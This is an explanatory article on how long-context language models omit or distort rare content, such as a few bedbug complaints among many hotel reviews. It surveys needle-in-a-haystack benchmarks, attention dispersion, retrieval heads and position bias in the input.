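# Hallucination and Omission in Long-Context Language Models, and the Case of Minority-Sentiment Content

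## Long inputs, and the ways an answer can depart from them

Language models produce text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. The newest ones accept inputs as long as several novels, and people use them to summarize or ask questions about material that few want to read in full, such as a year of hotel reviews, a patient's hospital record, or a stack of regulations. The answers sometimes contain things the material does not support, which researchers call hallucination, and sometimes leave out things the reader needed, which they call omission. Omissions are harder to catch because the answer contains no statement that a reader could doubt and check against the material.

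Omission is a particular worry for minority-sentiment content, meaning content whose positive or negative tone is shared by only a small part of the input. For example, a hotel might have 1,000 online reviews, of which 30, or 3%, report bedbugs, while the other 970 come from guests who liked their stay. Someone who asks a model to summarise all 1,000 reviews would presumably want to hear about the bedbugs. In 2015, the University of Kentucky's *UK Research* reported on a survey of almost 2,100 US travellers, which found that a single bedbug report in recent reviews lowered the value of a room by $38 a night for business travellers and $23 for leisure travellers. A maker of protective bedding paid for the research, so the exact sums deserve some caution.

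### Tokens, the context window and attention

Models process text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. If the average hotel review is 100 words long, the 1,000 reviews contain 100,000 words, or roughly 133,000 tokens. The conversion differs between models. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* equated a million tokens with about 750,000 words for one model and 555,000 for another. At the second rate, the same reviews would take up about 180,000 tokens.

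The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. It has to hold the instructions, the documents, any earlier conversation and the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can take up at most 922,000. The hotel reviews would fill less than a fifth of either window.

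So the reviews fit, but the model may not use all of them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall (the share of the relevant items that the model recovers) fall as the token count grows, an effect nicknamed "context rot". It gives no figures, though a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Much of the public measurement uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers plant a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. The bedbug reports are also a small target. If each of the 30 guests writes one 15-word sentence about the insects, those sentences total 450 words, under half a percent of the text, even though 3% of the reviews contain one.

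The model connects the reviews to the summary through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. To represent "it", the model compares that token with every earlier token, weights each by how well the two match, and blends information from all of them in proportion to the weights. "Chicken" and "road" receive large weights. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest. The model repeats this operation in each of its layers, and it may have a dozen layers or a hundred. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel,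 which may pick out different relationships between words.

The same thing happens when the model writes. It computes each next token from a blend of the reviews, the request and the summary so far. It does not go through the reviews one by one and tally them. The 30 reports influence the summary only as far as the weights carry them into it, unless the model first writes out a list or a count that later tokens can draw on.

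### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if it agrees with its input and factual if it agrees with the world, and it can be either one without the other. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction, and noted that some researchers had used "factual" to mean agreement with the source, which makes the two words interchangeable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still found several overlapping sets of categories in use, so two papers that each report a "hallucination rate" may have counted different things.

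A summary can be factually correct and still be a hallucination if it contradicts its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, includes a passage which states that water has a smell, so a summary that says water is odorless counts as a hallucination. Real cases are usually less odd, and can occur when facts a model learned in training override the document. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is given a text about Paris 2024 and still leans towards the answer "Tokyo".

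In the hotel example, the model has only the reviews and cannot check the rooms, so faithfulness is a fairer standard for its summary than truth. If a competitor had made up all 30 bedbug reports, a summary that repeated them would be faithful but would spread a falsehood. A summary that warned of bedbugs no reviewer had noticed would be unfaithful, even if it happened to be true.

### Omission, distortion and fabrication

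An omission occurs when the output leaves out input content that the task called for. For example, the hotel summary praises the location and the breakfast but doesn't mention bedbugs. A distortion alters something from the input, so that 30 reports of bedbugs become "minor cleanliness issues" or 3 reports. A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the input supports, such as a claim that the management has since treated the rooms when no review mentions treatment.

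Distortions are easy to overlook because most of the sentence is right. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, sorted the distortions that models make with technical regulations into five types. A model may change a pressure limit of 70 megapascals to 75, or keep the number and change the unit. It may widen a rule about stationary storage to all storage systems. It may change "shall" to "should", which turns a duty into advice. Or it may drop the condition under which a rule applies. Dropping a condition looks like an omission, but it belongs with the distortions because it makes the remaining sentence false.

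A practical way to tell a distortion from a fabrication is to look for the passage that the faulty sentence came from, since only a distortion has one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a list of ten errors for summaries of financial texts that covers both faults. The list includes flipped negations, wrong numbers and lost qualifiers, which distort an existing passage, and has a separate entry for details that the model made up.

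None of the ten entries covers a subject that the summary leaves out altogether, so such a check would find no error in a hotel summary that omitted the bedbugs but was otherwise accurate. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, count output that ignores or contradicts the input as a faithfulness hallucination. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts hallucinations and omissions separately. It defines hallucinations as claims without support in the input or in medical knowledge, and omissions as relevant or clinically important facts that the model left out.

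The study used a language model to judge the step-by-step reasoning that other models wrote about patient records. Counting omissions separately showed that MeLLaMA-70B-Chat, a model trained mainly to answer medical questions, left out far more than the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. When the judge flagged an omission, human experts agreed in about 98% of cases. That figure doesn't account for omissions the judge missed, and a judge that reads a long record can overlook things too.

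Omission also depends more than the other faults on a prior decision about what matters. A 150-word summary of 1,000 reviews has to leave out nearly everything, and only some of the gaps are errors. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for detecting omissions in summaries of hospital records, learns from older discharge summaries which parts of a record clinicians chose to include, then checks whether a new summary covers the parts they would probably have wanted. In a blinded review, clinicians confirmed omissions it had found. The method needs an archive of expert summaries, and it will fail to flag whatever those experts habitually left out. Hotel reviews have no such archive, so someone has to decide explicitly what a summary should include, such as reports of bedbugs.

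### Failing to find and failing to report

A retrieval failure occurs when the model does not pick up the relevant content in its input. A generation failure occurs when the model picks up the content but leaves it out, alters it or refuses to answer. Either can produce the summary that leaves out the bedbugs. The 30 reports may have received so little weight that they barely affected the model's computation, or the model may have picked them up and then filled a short overview with location and breakfast. The reader gets the same text in both cases. "Minor cleanliness issues" is just as ambiguous, because a model could produce it by picking up two mild reports out of 30, or by picking up all 30 and softening them.

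*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system tells an insurance officer that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser, a type of water heater, although the policy excludes it. The software that selects passages for the model may have missed the exclusion clause, or the model may have contradicted a clause that was in its context. The book proposes distinguishing these cases with two scores, one for how much of the needed material reached the context and one for how faithful the answer was to the material in the context. A rule based on these scores identified the right cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. Real cases will be harder to diagnose because another model has to estimate both scores.

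The rule works because the insurance system has a search step that an outsider can inspect. When all 1,000 reviews sit in the context window, every clause has "reached the context", and the model finds the relevant ones internally. Even then, a model can find the right text and fail to use it. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used small classifiers to read the model's internal values. These could often locate the answer in the input when the model answered wrongly or answered that the information was missing. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B could retrieve all the evidence from a long input and still fail problems that they solved when the input was short. Much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. Better search alone would not have fixed those answers. Both models are small by the standards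 of late 2026, however, and the size of the loss may not carry over to larger ones.

### Rare content and negative content

The bedbug reports are both rare and negative, but negative reports are not always rare. At a second hotel, also with 1,000 reviews, 970 reviews report bedbugs and 30 are favourable, so the favourable reviews are the rare ones.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare (3% of reviews)** | 30 bedbug reports, in the first hotel | 30 favourable reviews, in the second hotel |
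| **Common (97% of reviews)** | 970 bedbug reports, in the second hotel | 970 favourable reviews, in the first hotel |

If a model drops rare content regardless of tone, its summary of the second hotel should omit the praise. If it drops negative content regardless of how common it is, that summary should understate an infestation that nearly every guest reported. If both tendencies exist, both make the model more likely to drop the first hotel's 30 bedbug reports, which are rare and negative.

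Ordinary review sets seldom allow this comparison because hotels like the second one are scarce. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia. On most platforms, most reviews were at the positive end of the scale, with a few in the middle and some at the negative end, though the degree varied by platform. Complaints in such data are usually rare, so if summaries omit more complaints than praise, the cause could be either a bias against negative content or a preference for frequent content regardless of tone.

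### Who relies on the summaries

Travellers already encounter the hotel problem. For the July/August 2026 issue of Which? Travel, a magazine of the British consumer organisation Which?, Kate Pasola investigated the AI-written summaries on the review site Tripadvisor. The summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria in Cape Verde rated its cleanliness "spotless", although in March the reviews beneath it had contained 102 mentions of food poisoning, not necessarily from 102 sick guests. Several reviewers of a hotel in Turkey reported sexual harassment by staff, but its summary called the service "friendly" and mentioned "lapses" that "a few" had noted, which distorts the complaints by softening them. Which? picked its examples, so they show that such summaries exist, but not how common they are.

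Tripadvisor said its system looks for the most common themes and treats all reviews equally regardless of rating, so its summaries may leave out serious but relatively rare problems. If so, the omission of food poisoning may be neither a retrieval failure nor a generation failure. The system's task was to report common themes, not to tell a traveller whether the food is safe. In its reply to Which?, the company rejected the premise of the investigation, saying that readers can click through to the reviews and that it suppresses summaries for listings with warnings about incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. Google's overview of the same Cape Verde hotel did warn of "potential for illness", so a short summary can include such a warning.

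Hospital staff are in a similar position. *OmitEHR* names three tools that summarise patient records at the point of care, from the records company Epic, Stanford and Penn Medicine. A long record can mention an allergy only once, in a nurse's note from years ago, so the allergy can be as scarce there as bedbugs are in the reviews. Summaries of regulations can mislead lawyers and compliance officers by altering limits or dropping conditions, errors that Liu and colleagues catalogued. In a public consultation on a planning proposal, 3% of the responses might come from residents of the one street that would flood. An official who reads only a summary of the common themes may then approve the scheme without having heard of the flooding.

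## The needle-in-a-haystack test and what a high score shows

In the best-known needle-in-a-haystack test, from 2023, Greg Kamradt planted a single fact in a long run of Paul Graham's essays and asked a model a question that the fact answered. He repeated this with inputs of different lengths and with the fact at different positions in the text, as LangChain's *Multi Needle in a Haystack* describes. A high score shows that a model can find one sentence in a very long text when the user has said what to look for, but summarizing 1,000 hotel reviews requires more than that.

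### How the test works

In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber ran an extended version of the test on 18 models. For one needle, they started with the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" They searched the essays in the haystack to make sure that none already answered it, because a second answer would have made the scores meaningless. Then they wrote the needle, a sentence in which the narrator recalls that the classmate's best tip was to write every week.

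They assembled the essays into a haystack of one of eight lengths, inserted the needle at one of 11 positions, and gave the model the text and the question. This made 88 combinations of length and position for each pairing of a needle with a haystack. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers.

Testers often plot such results as a heat map, a grid of cells coloured by score, with input length along one side and the depth of the needle along the other. The cell for 100,000 tokens and 50% depth, for example, represents a needle with about 50,000 tokens before and after it. A cluster of low-scoring cells shows where in the input the model tends to fail, which an average would hide.

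Some early scores were poor. Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in late 2023, had an overall accuracy of 27% on Kamradt's test, according to Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*. It did worse as the input grew and generally better when the needle was near the end, although it always succeeded when the needle was the first sentence. Anthropic reran the test with several changes, including a needle closer in topic to the essays. Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from a document with too little information, so the model may sometimes have found the needle but declined to rely on it. That would be a generation failure, and the overall score doesn't distinguish generation failures from retrieval failures.

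Hong and colleagues note that leading models had near-perfect scores on the standard test by 2025. The test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones, and researchers have asked why it is so easy. It is easy because the test question repeats words from the needle, the needle has little to do with the surrounding text, and there is only one needle to find.

### Taking away the shared words

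*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) found that about 90% of the words in the question in Kamradt's test also occur in the needle, so a model can do well by matching words. The paper introduces a test in which this overlap is 7%. One needle states that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know from training that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder question replaces Dresden with Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in that state.

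The haystacks were made of short snippets from ten books. The researchers first removed sentences that might pass for an answer or closely resembled the question's keywords. They ran 7,540 tests per model at each length, combining 58 question-needle pairs, five haystacks and 26 positions. The longest input was 32,000 tokens, a fraction of the models' official limits.

All 12 models in the main comparison had advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens, and most did well when the input was short. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored no more than about half of what they had scored on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 29.8%. These are models from 2024, and the percentages say little about what a model of late 2026 would score. The comparison between different questions put to the same model is more informative.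 The researchers made it with Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the question mentions | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The needle's own keyword (the opera house) | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Something one link away (Dresden) | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One link away, with four names to choose from | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Something two links away (Saxony) | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
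| Two links away, with four names to choose from | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

The words in brackets are one example, and the percentages cover the whole set of needles. When the question contained the needle's keyword, length made no difference. Without the keyword, the model missed nearly half of the one-link questions at 32,000 tokens. Offering four names as possible answers restored most of the accuracy, even though the model still had to make the same link. Guessing among four names would be right only 25% of the time, so it can't account for much of the recovery. The list apparently helped because each name also occurred in the text, so the model again had something to match.

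Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on long inputs, but accuracy remained low. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned in writing before it answered, its accuracy on two-link questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9% to 34.3%. On the ten hardest pairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason this way, fell from 99.9% on short inputs to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

Hotel guests may describe the same problem in different words. A traveller who asks whether any review mentions bedbugs gives the model a word to match, but that word doesn't appear in a review that says "I woke up with bites all over my arms." If the traveller asks only whether the rooms are clean, the question shares almost no words with either kind of complaint.

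Hong and colleagues objected that 72.4% of the NoLiMa pairs require outside knowledge, so the test mixes two difficulties. The objection is partly fair, although the models had mostly shown on short inputs that they had the knowledge. To separate the two difficulties, Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles for each question. All eight answered it, but some were close to the question in meaning and wording and others were only loosely related. They measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that a program can compare texts. The better models handled even the loosely related needles when the input was short, but as it grew, accuracy fell faster on these than on the close ones. Chroma, the company behind the study, sells retrieval software and so has some interest in showing that long inputs are not enough, but it published the code for others to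 check.

### A needle that blends in

If needles are easy to find because they are out of place, needles that fit their surroundings should be harder to find. Hong and colleagues tested this by putting two sets of needles in each of two haystacks, Graham's essays and a collection of research papers. One set was about writing advice, a common theme in the essays, and the other about search software, a common theme in the papers. In the essays, the models did much better with the search-software needles, as expected. In the papers, they did almost equally well with both sets.

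The researchers concluded that two topics were too few to generalise from. Their similarity scores make the result even odder. Relative to the needles that matched each haystack's topic, the writing needles stood out more from the papers than the search needles did from the essays, yet standing out did not help in the papers. The simple rule that blending in makes a needle harder to find therefore does not fit both haystacks.

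They also shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, and all 18 models did better, on average, on the shuffled text. Nobody has a firm explanation for this, since one might expect a stray sentence to be most noticeable when it interrupts a coherent essay. A file of hotel reviews falls between the two, because each review is coherent but has no logical connection to the next. The experiment doesn't show which haystack it resembles more.

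Distractors, which resemble the needle or the question but don't contain the answer, had a clearer effect. For the question about the classmate's best advice, the researchers wrote four: a tip from a college professor, the classmate's worst advice, a tip from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator had once thought was the best but no longer did. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding all four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the input. When they failed, GPT models tended to give a confident false answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were more likely to say that the text contained no answer.

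Reviews are full of distractors. A guest who writes "I'd read about bedbugs here but we didn't see any" uses the keyword but reports the opposite experience. In NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues added a single irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword. GPT-4o had kept at least 85% of its short-input score up to 8,000 tokens, but with the added sentence it did so only up to 1,000.

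The simplest test in *Context Rot* used one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere among the copies. The model had to reproduce the text exactly. All the models did this less accurately as the text grew, and they were more likely to put the different word in the right place if it came early. Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out that "apples" appeared among the copies of "apple" and offered to correct it to match the pattern. In those cases it had found the minority item and proposed removing it. Copying 10,000 words is an unusual task, though, and some of the errors probably came from writing out the copy rather than from failing to find the different word.

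### More than one needle

A traveller might want to know how many bedbug reports there are, which would require the model to find all 30 needles. LangChain found that models recovered a smaller share of the planted facts as the number of facts grew, and did even worse when they had to reason about them. *Needle Threading* (2024) gave models between one and 25 keys and asked for the value stored under each. It found that for the stronger models, the number of needles mattered very little and the length of the input mattered far more. Several models fell below 20% accuracy near the limit of their context windows, while GPT-4o was close to perfect. The two results may differ partly because an exact key is the best possible clue to where its value is, and a traveller would not have an exact phrase to look up for each of the 30 reports.

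RULER, a collection of 13 tests that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, extends the needle test to other kinds of task. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) sorts RULER's tasks into retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. Tracing means following a chain of linked statements. For example, one guest might write that she had the room next to the lift, and another that the room next to the lift was infested. Aggregation means combining information from across the input, as in counting the complaints. It is the closest of the four to summarising reviews, because no single passage contains the answer.

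RULER also popularised the idea of effective length, the longest input on which a model still does acceptably well. Llama 3.1 70B has an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, but Modarressi and colleagues report an effective length of 32,000 tokens on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa. The passing score for this model is lower on NoLiMa (80.3%) than on RULER (85.6%), so the difference in thresholds doesn't explain the gap. By RULER's standard, the model's effective length on NoLiMa would be 1,000 tokens. A claim that a model "handles" some number of tokens therefore means little without the name of the task.

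### Shorter needles

Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, varied the length of the needle. For each of a set of questions from biomedicine, general knowledge and mathematics, they prepared a short, a medium and a long passage containing the answer. For a question about the position of a genetic variant, the short passage was one sentence that gave the position and the nearest gene. The long one added the database query and the rows it returned. They placed each passage at different points among documents that covered related subjects but did not contain the answer.

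Seven models all did better with longer passages. On the biomedical questions, with the results averaged over all positions, the scores were:

| | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% |

The short passages contained enough information, since the models in the table scored between 96% and 98% when they saw a short biomedical passage on its own. Position also mattered more for short passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the short passage came first and 33% when it came near the end, compared with 84% and 65% for the long passage.

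Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a long passage attracts more attention because it contains more relevant words. They acknowledge that a long passage also makes up a larger share of the input, so they can't tell whether its length or its share is responsible. The long biomedical passages also give the answer twice, in the database rows and in the closing sentence, so repetition may have helped as much as length did.

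Each bedbug report is one short sentence, the kind of needle that the models handled worst. But 30 guests reported bedbugs, so a model that misses most of the reports could still pick up the subject from the others. If only one guest makes a complaint, a model that misses it has no other report to pick it up from.

### Scores in 2026

Developers don't all report the same tests. When Mai and Attia compared ten models with context windows of at least 300,000 tokens, they found that Amazon had published a needle-in-a-haystack result for two of its Nova models and no long-context result for a third. They ran all ten on the same five tasks, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

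One of the five, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), has become a common successor to Kamradt's test. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. For example, the user may ask for a poem about tapirs several times and get a different poem each time. At the end, the model has to reproduce the second poem about tapirs, preceded by a specified random string of characters. If the string is missing, the answer scores zero. Otherwise, a program scores how closely the text matches the right poem. The other tapir poems are strong distractors because they fit the words "poem" and "tapirs" equally well.

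GraphWalks instead gives the model a list of connections between points with meaningless names and has it start from one point and work outwards along the connections. Its F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of returned items that are relevant.

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on an eight-needle version of MRCR in September 2026. The blog Agentpedia reports GraphWalks figures from the system card (the technical report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic (2026) released in June.

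| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| GraphWalks, F1 | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, F1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

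Eight-needle MRCR is saturated up to 512,000 tokens and nearly saturated up to a million. The 96.3% is the average similarity between the model's answers and the correct texts, so the model didn't necessarily choose the right text 96.3% of the time. An answer that reproduces the wrong tapir poem can still earn some credit for phrases it shares with the right one.

Scores on the version of GraphWalks in the table still had room to improve in June. On an easier version, in which the model only has to name the points that lead directly to a given point, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with a million tokens. Length alone does not explain the fall from 91.1 to 79.4. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer GraphWalks input describes a larger network, which is harder to search regardless of input length.

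Both companies have since released newer models, announced in November in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table may understate what the best models can do in December 2026. The 1,000 hotel reviews are already well within the range where GPT-6 Astra retrieves the requested text almost without error. If such a model leaves the bedbugs out of its summary, the length of the input alone is unlikely to be the reason.

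### What a perfect score leaves untested

A bedbug report in a set of hotel reviews has the same length and style as its neighbours and mentions the same rooms and breakfast. Kamradt's needle did not resemble the surrounding text in this way. MRCR comes closer, since its eight needles can be poems on one subject, but these are hard to distinguish only from one another. They also don't contradict the rest of the conversation, whereas the bedbug reports contradict 970 satisfied guests. *Not All Needles Are Found* varies how facts are distributed through the input, which makes its haystacks more like real documents.

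A bigger gap is that the user in every one of these tests asks for something specific: the classmate's advice, the character who has been to Dresden, or the second poem about tapirs. The request specifies what would count as an answer. Someone who asks for a summary of 1,000 reviews has not mentioned bedbugs and may not suspect that there are any. The model has to find the reviews that mention them and judge that they belong in a short summary. A closer test would hide a few complaints among favourable reviews, or the reverse, and ask only for a summary.

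Open-ended requests are harder to score, which is probably one reason these tests rarely include them. One of Mai and Attia's five tasks was to summarize a novel's plot. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A summary that omits a brief but decisive event could lose very little of its score, or none if the reference omits the event too.

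OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as trained to include only the context that matters in its outputs and to leave out unnecessary information. Most readers of long documents would welcome that. But when a request is open, the model selects what to include, and its 100% score on MRCR is not evidence that it would mention the bedbugs.

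## Why models fail to find buried content

A summary may omit the bedbugs because the model never found the 30 reports. Every report competes with the rest of the input for attention. It can receive too little because the input is very long, because it is in an unfavourable place, or because the other reviews resemble it. Researchers have derived some of these effects mathematically and measured others inside models, mostly small ones whose inner workings can be inspected.

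### Attention thins out as the input grows

Attention weights come from a function called softmax, which converts a score for how well each earlier token matches. With n tokens and scores s₁ to sₙ, the weight on token i is:

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Because the scores are exponents, modest differences in score become large differences in weight. A token that scores 1 point more than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 10 points more gets about 22,000 times the weight.

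Suppose that the needle is a single token with score s + Δ, and that the other n − 1 tokens all score s. The needle's weight is e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + (n − 1)e^s). Dividing the top and bottom by e^s leaves:

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

So the weight depends only on the margin Δ and the length of the input. Setting the formula equal to a target weight w and solving for Δ gives the margin that the needle needs to keep that weight:

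Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

| Tokens in the input | Needle's weight if Δ = 10 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.5 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

A margin of 10 gives the needle nearly all the attention among 1,000 tokens but very little among a million. For the needle to keep the same weight, the margin has to grow like ln n, or about 2.3 points each time the input becomes ten times longer.

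*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the margin can't grow forever, because attention scores in a transformer, the design that most language models share, have upper and lower limits. Every attention weight must therefore shrink towards zero once the input is long enough, an effect called dispersion. The proof doesn't give the length at which dispersion starts to cause errors, so it doesn't show that a million tokens is too many.

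*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) demonstrates the effect with the card game SET and an attention layer whose weights the researchers set by hand. They varied the temperature, a number that divides all the scores. Lowering it widens the margins between scores. The temperature that worked best for a table of 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. When they lowered the temperature in line with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs, the layer was right at every size tested, up to 364 cards. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures at the scale of a million tokens to dispersion, and one of the remedies it studies also multiplies the scores by a logarithm.

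The one-needle formula gives every competitor the same score, but real scores vary. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the correction a model needs depends on how many competitors score close to the top. If only a handful do, the rest of a long input matters little. The formula also leaves out that a real model combines many sets of weights over many layers, so a weight of 0.02 in one set does not mean a 2% chance of a right answer.

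Some models use sparse attention, which gives weight only to a shortlist of tokens. For these models, n in the formula is the length of the shortlist, and a needle left off the shortlist gets no weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. The margin this function requires does not grow with the input, as long as the number of important tokens stays the same.

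GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval at half a million tokens shows that dispersion need not cause errors at that length. But sharpening attention only helps if the right token has the highest score. At a temperature of zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, so there is no dispersion. A network run this way in *Attention at Absolute Zero* was still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, because its scores were slightly off.

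### Retrieval heads

Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own set of weights. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy a needle into a model's answer. For each token the model wrote, they checked which input token each head weighted most. A head got a hit if that input token was in the needle and matched the token being written. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens on which it got a hit, so nine hits on a ten-token needle give 0.9.

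The researchers averaged each attention head's retrieval score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half or more scored zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads were active in every context, while weaker ones responded only to certain tokens or contexts. Later training hardly changed which heads retrieved information. Scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants, but below 0.1 between unrelated model families.

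The researchers then switched off retrieval heads to test whether the models depended on them. In one test, the needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some of the retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them off, it wrote a fluent recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's needle score below 50, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, which are closer to ordinary use, switching off retrieval heads lowered F1 scores by 9.2% and 23.1%, and switching off random heads made no significant difference.

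Models also fail when all their retrieval heads are intact. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token of the input, which often receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. When it quoted the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. So a failure to find something can cause fabrication as well as omission, and a model that missed the complaints could still write confidently about "spotless rooms".

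*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps Wu and colleagues' copying test and tries to improve the heads it identifies. But the test suits needle retrieval better than summarization. A summary that turns "I woke up with bites all over my arms" into "some guests reported bedbugs" copies almost nothing, so the heads that matter for it may not have high copying scores.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) used a broader test, which scores heads by how strongly the question's tokens match the passage that answers it. About 1% to 2% of heads stood out, and the ranking barely changed on new questions. But this test still requires a question, so neither method shows which heads, if any, would pick out a complaint when the user asks only for a summary.

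### Position in the input

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made position the best-known explanation for missed content. It tested models by giving them a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varying where that document appeared in the input. It also ran a similar test with key-value pairs. Accuracy often followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5, moving the document to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The curve was not universal, since some models did the key-value task perfectly.

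One proposed cause is causal masking, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. If an input has three tokens and each divides its weight equally among those it can draw on, the third token is an equal blend of all three after one layer. The next layer blends all three again, but half of the second token's content now comes from the first. After two layers, 61% of the third token's blend comes from the first token and 11% from the third token itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

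*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows in a simplified network with one attention head per layer and no information about word order.

Causal masking favours the beginning of the input, while position encoding, which gives the model information about word order, favours the end. Some encodings subtract from each score in proportion to distance. If they subtract 0.01 per token, a token 1,000 places back loses 10 points, as much as the needle's entire margin in the earlier example. Content in the middle gets neither advantage. *Found in the Middle* (2024) changed the position encoding of existing models and narrowed the accuracy gap by about 2% to 4%, so encoding was probably only part of the cause.

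Training data may also produce the curve. A later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), trained models on different kinds of recall. Tasks requiring recall over a long stretch produced a preference for the beginning, and tasks weighted towards recent items produced a preference for the end. Training on both produced the U-shaped curve. On this account, the bias is an adaptation to what the model had to retrieve in training, much like a similar curve in human memory.

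*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues instead that the bias follows from the architecture and exists before any training. It also finds that the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training. But 100 steps are a tiny part of a model's training, and results from finished models suggest that the bias is not permanent.

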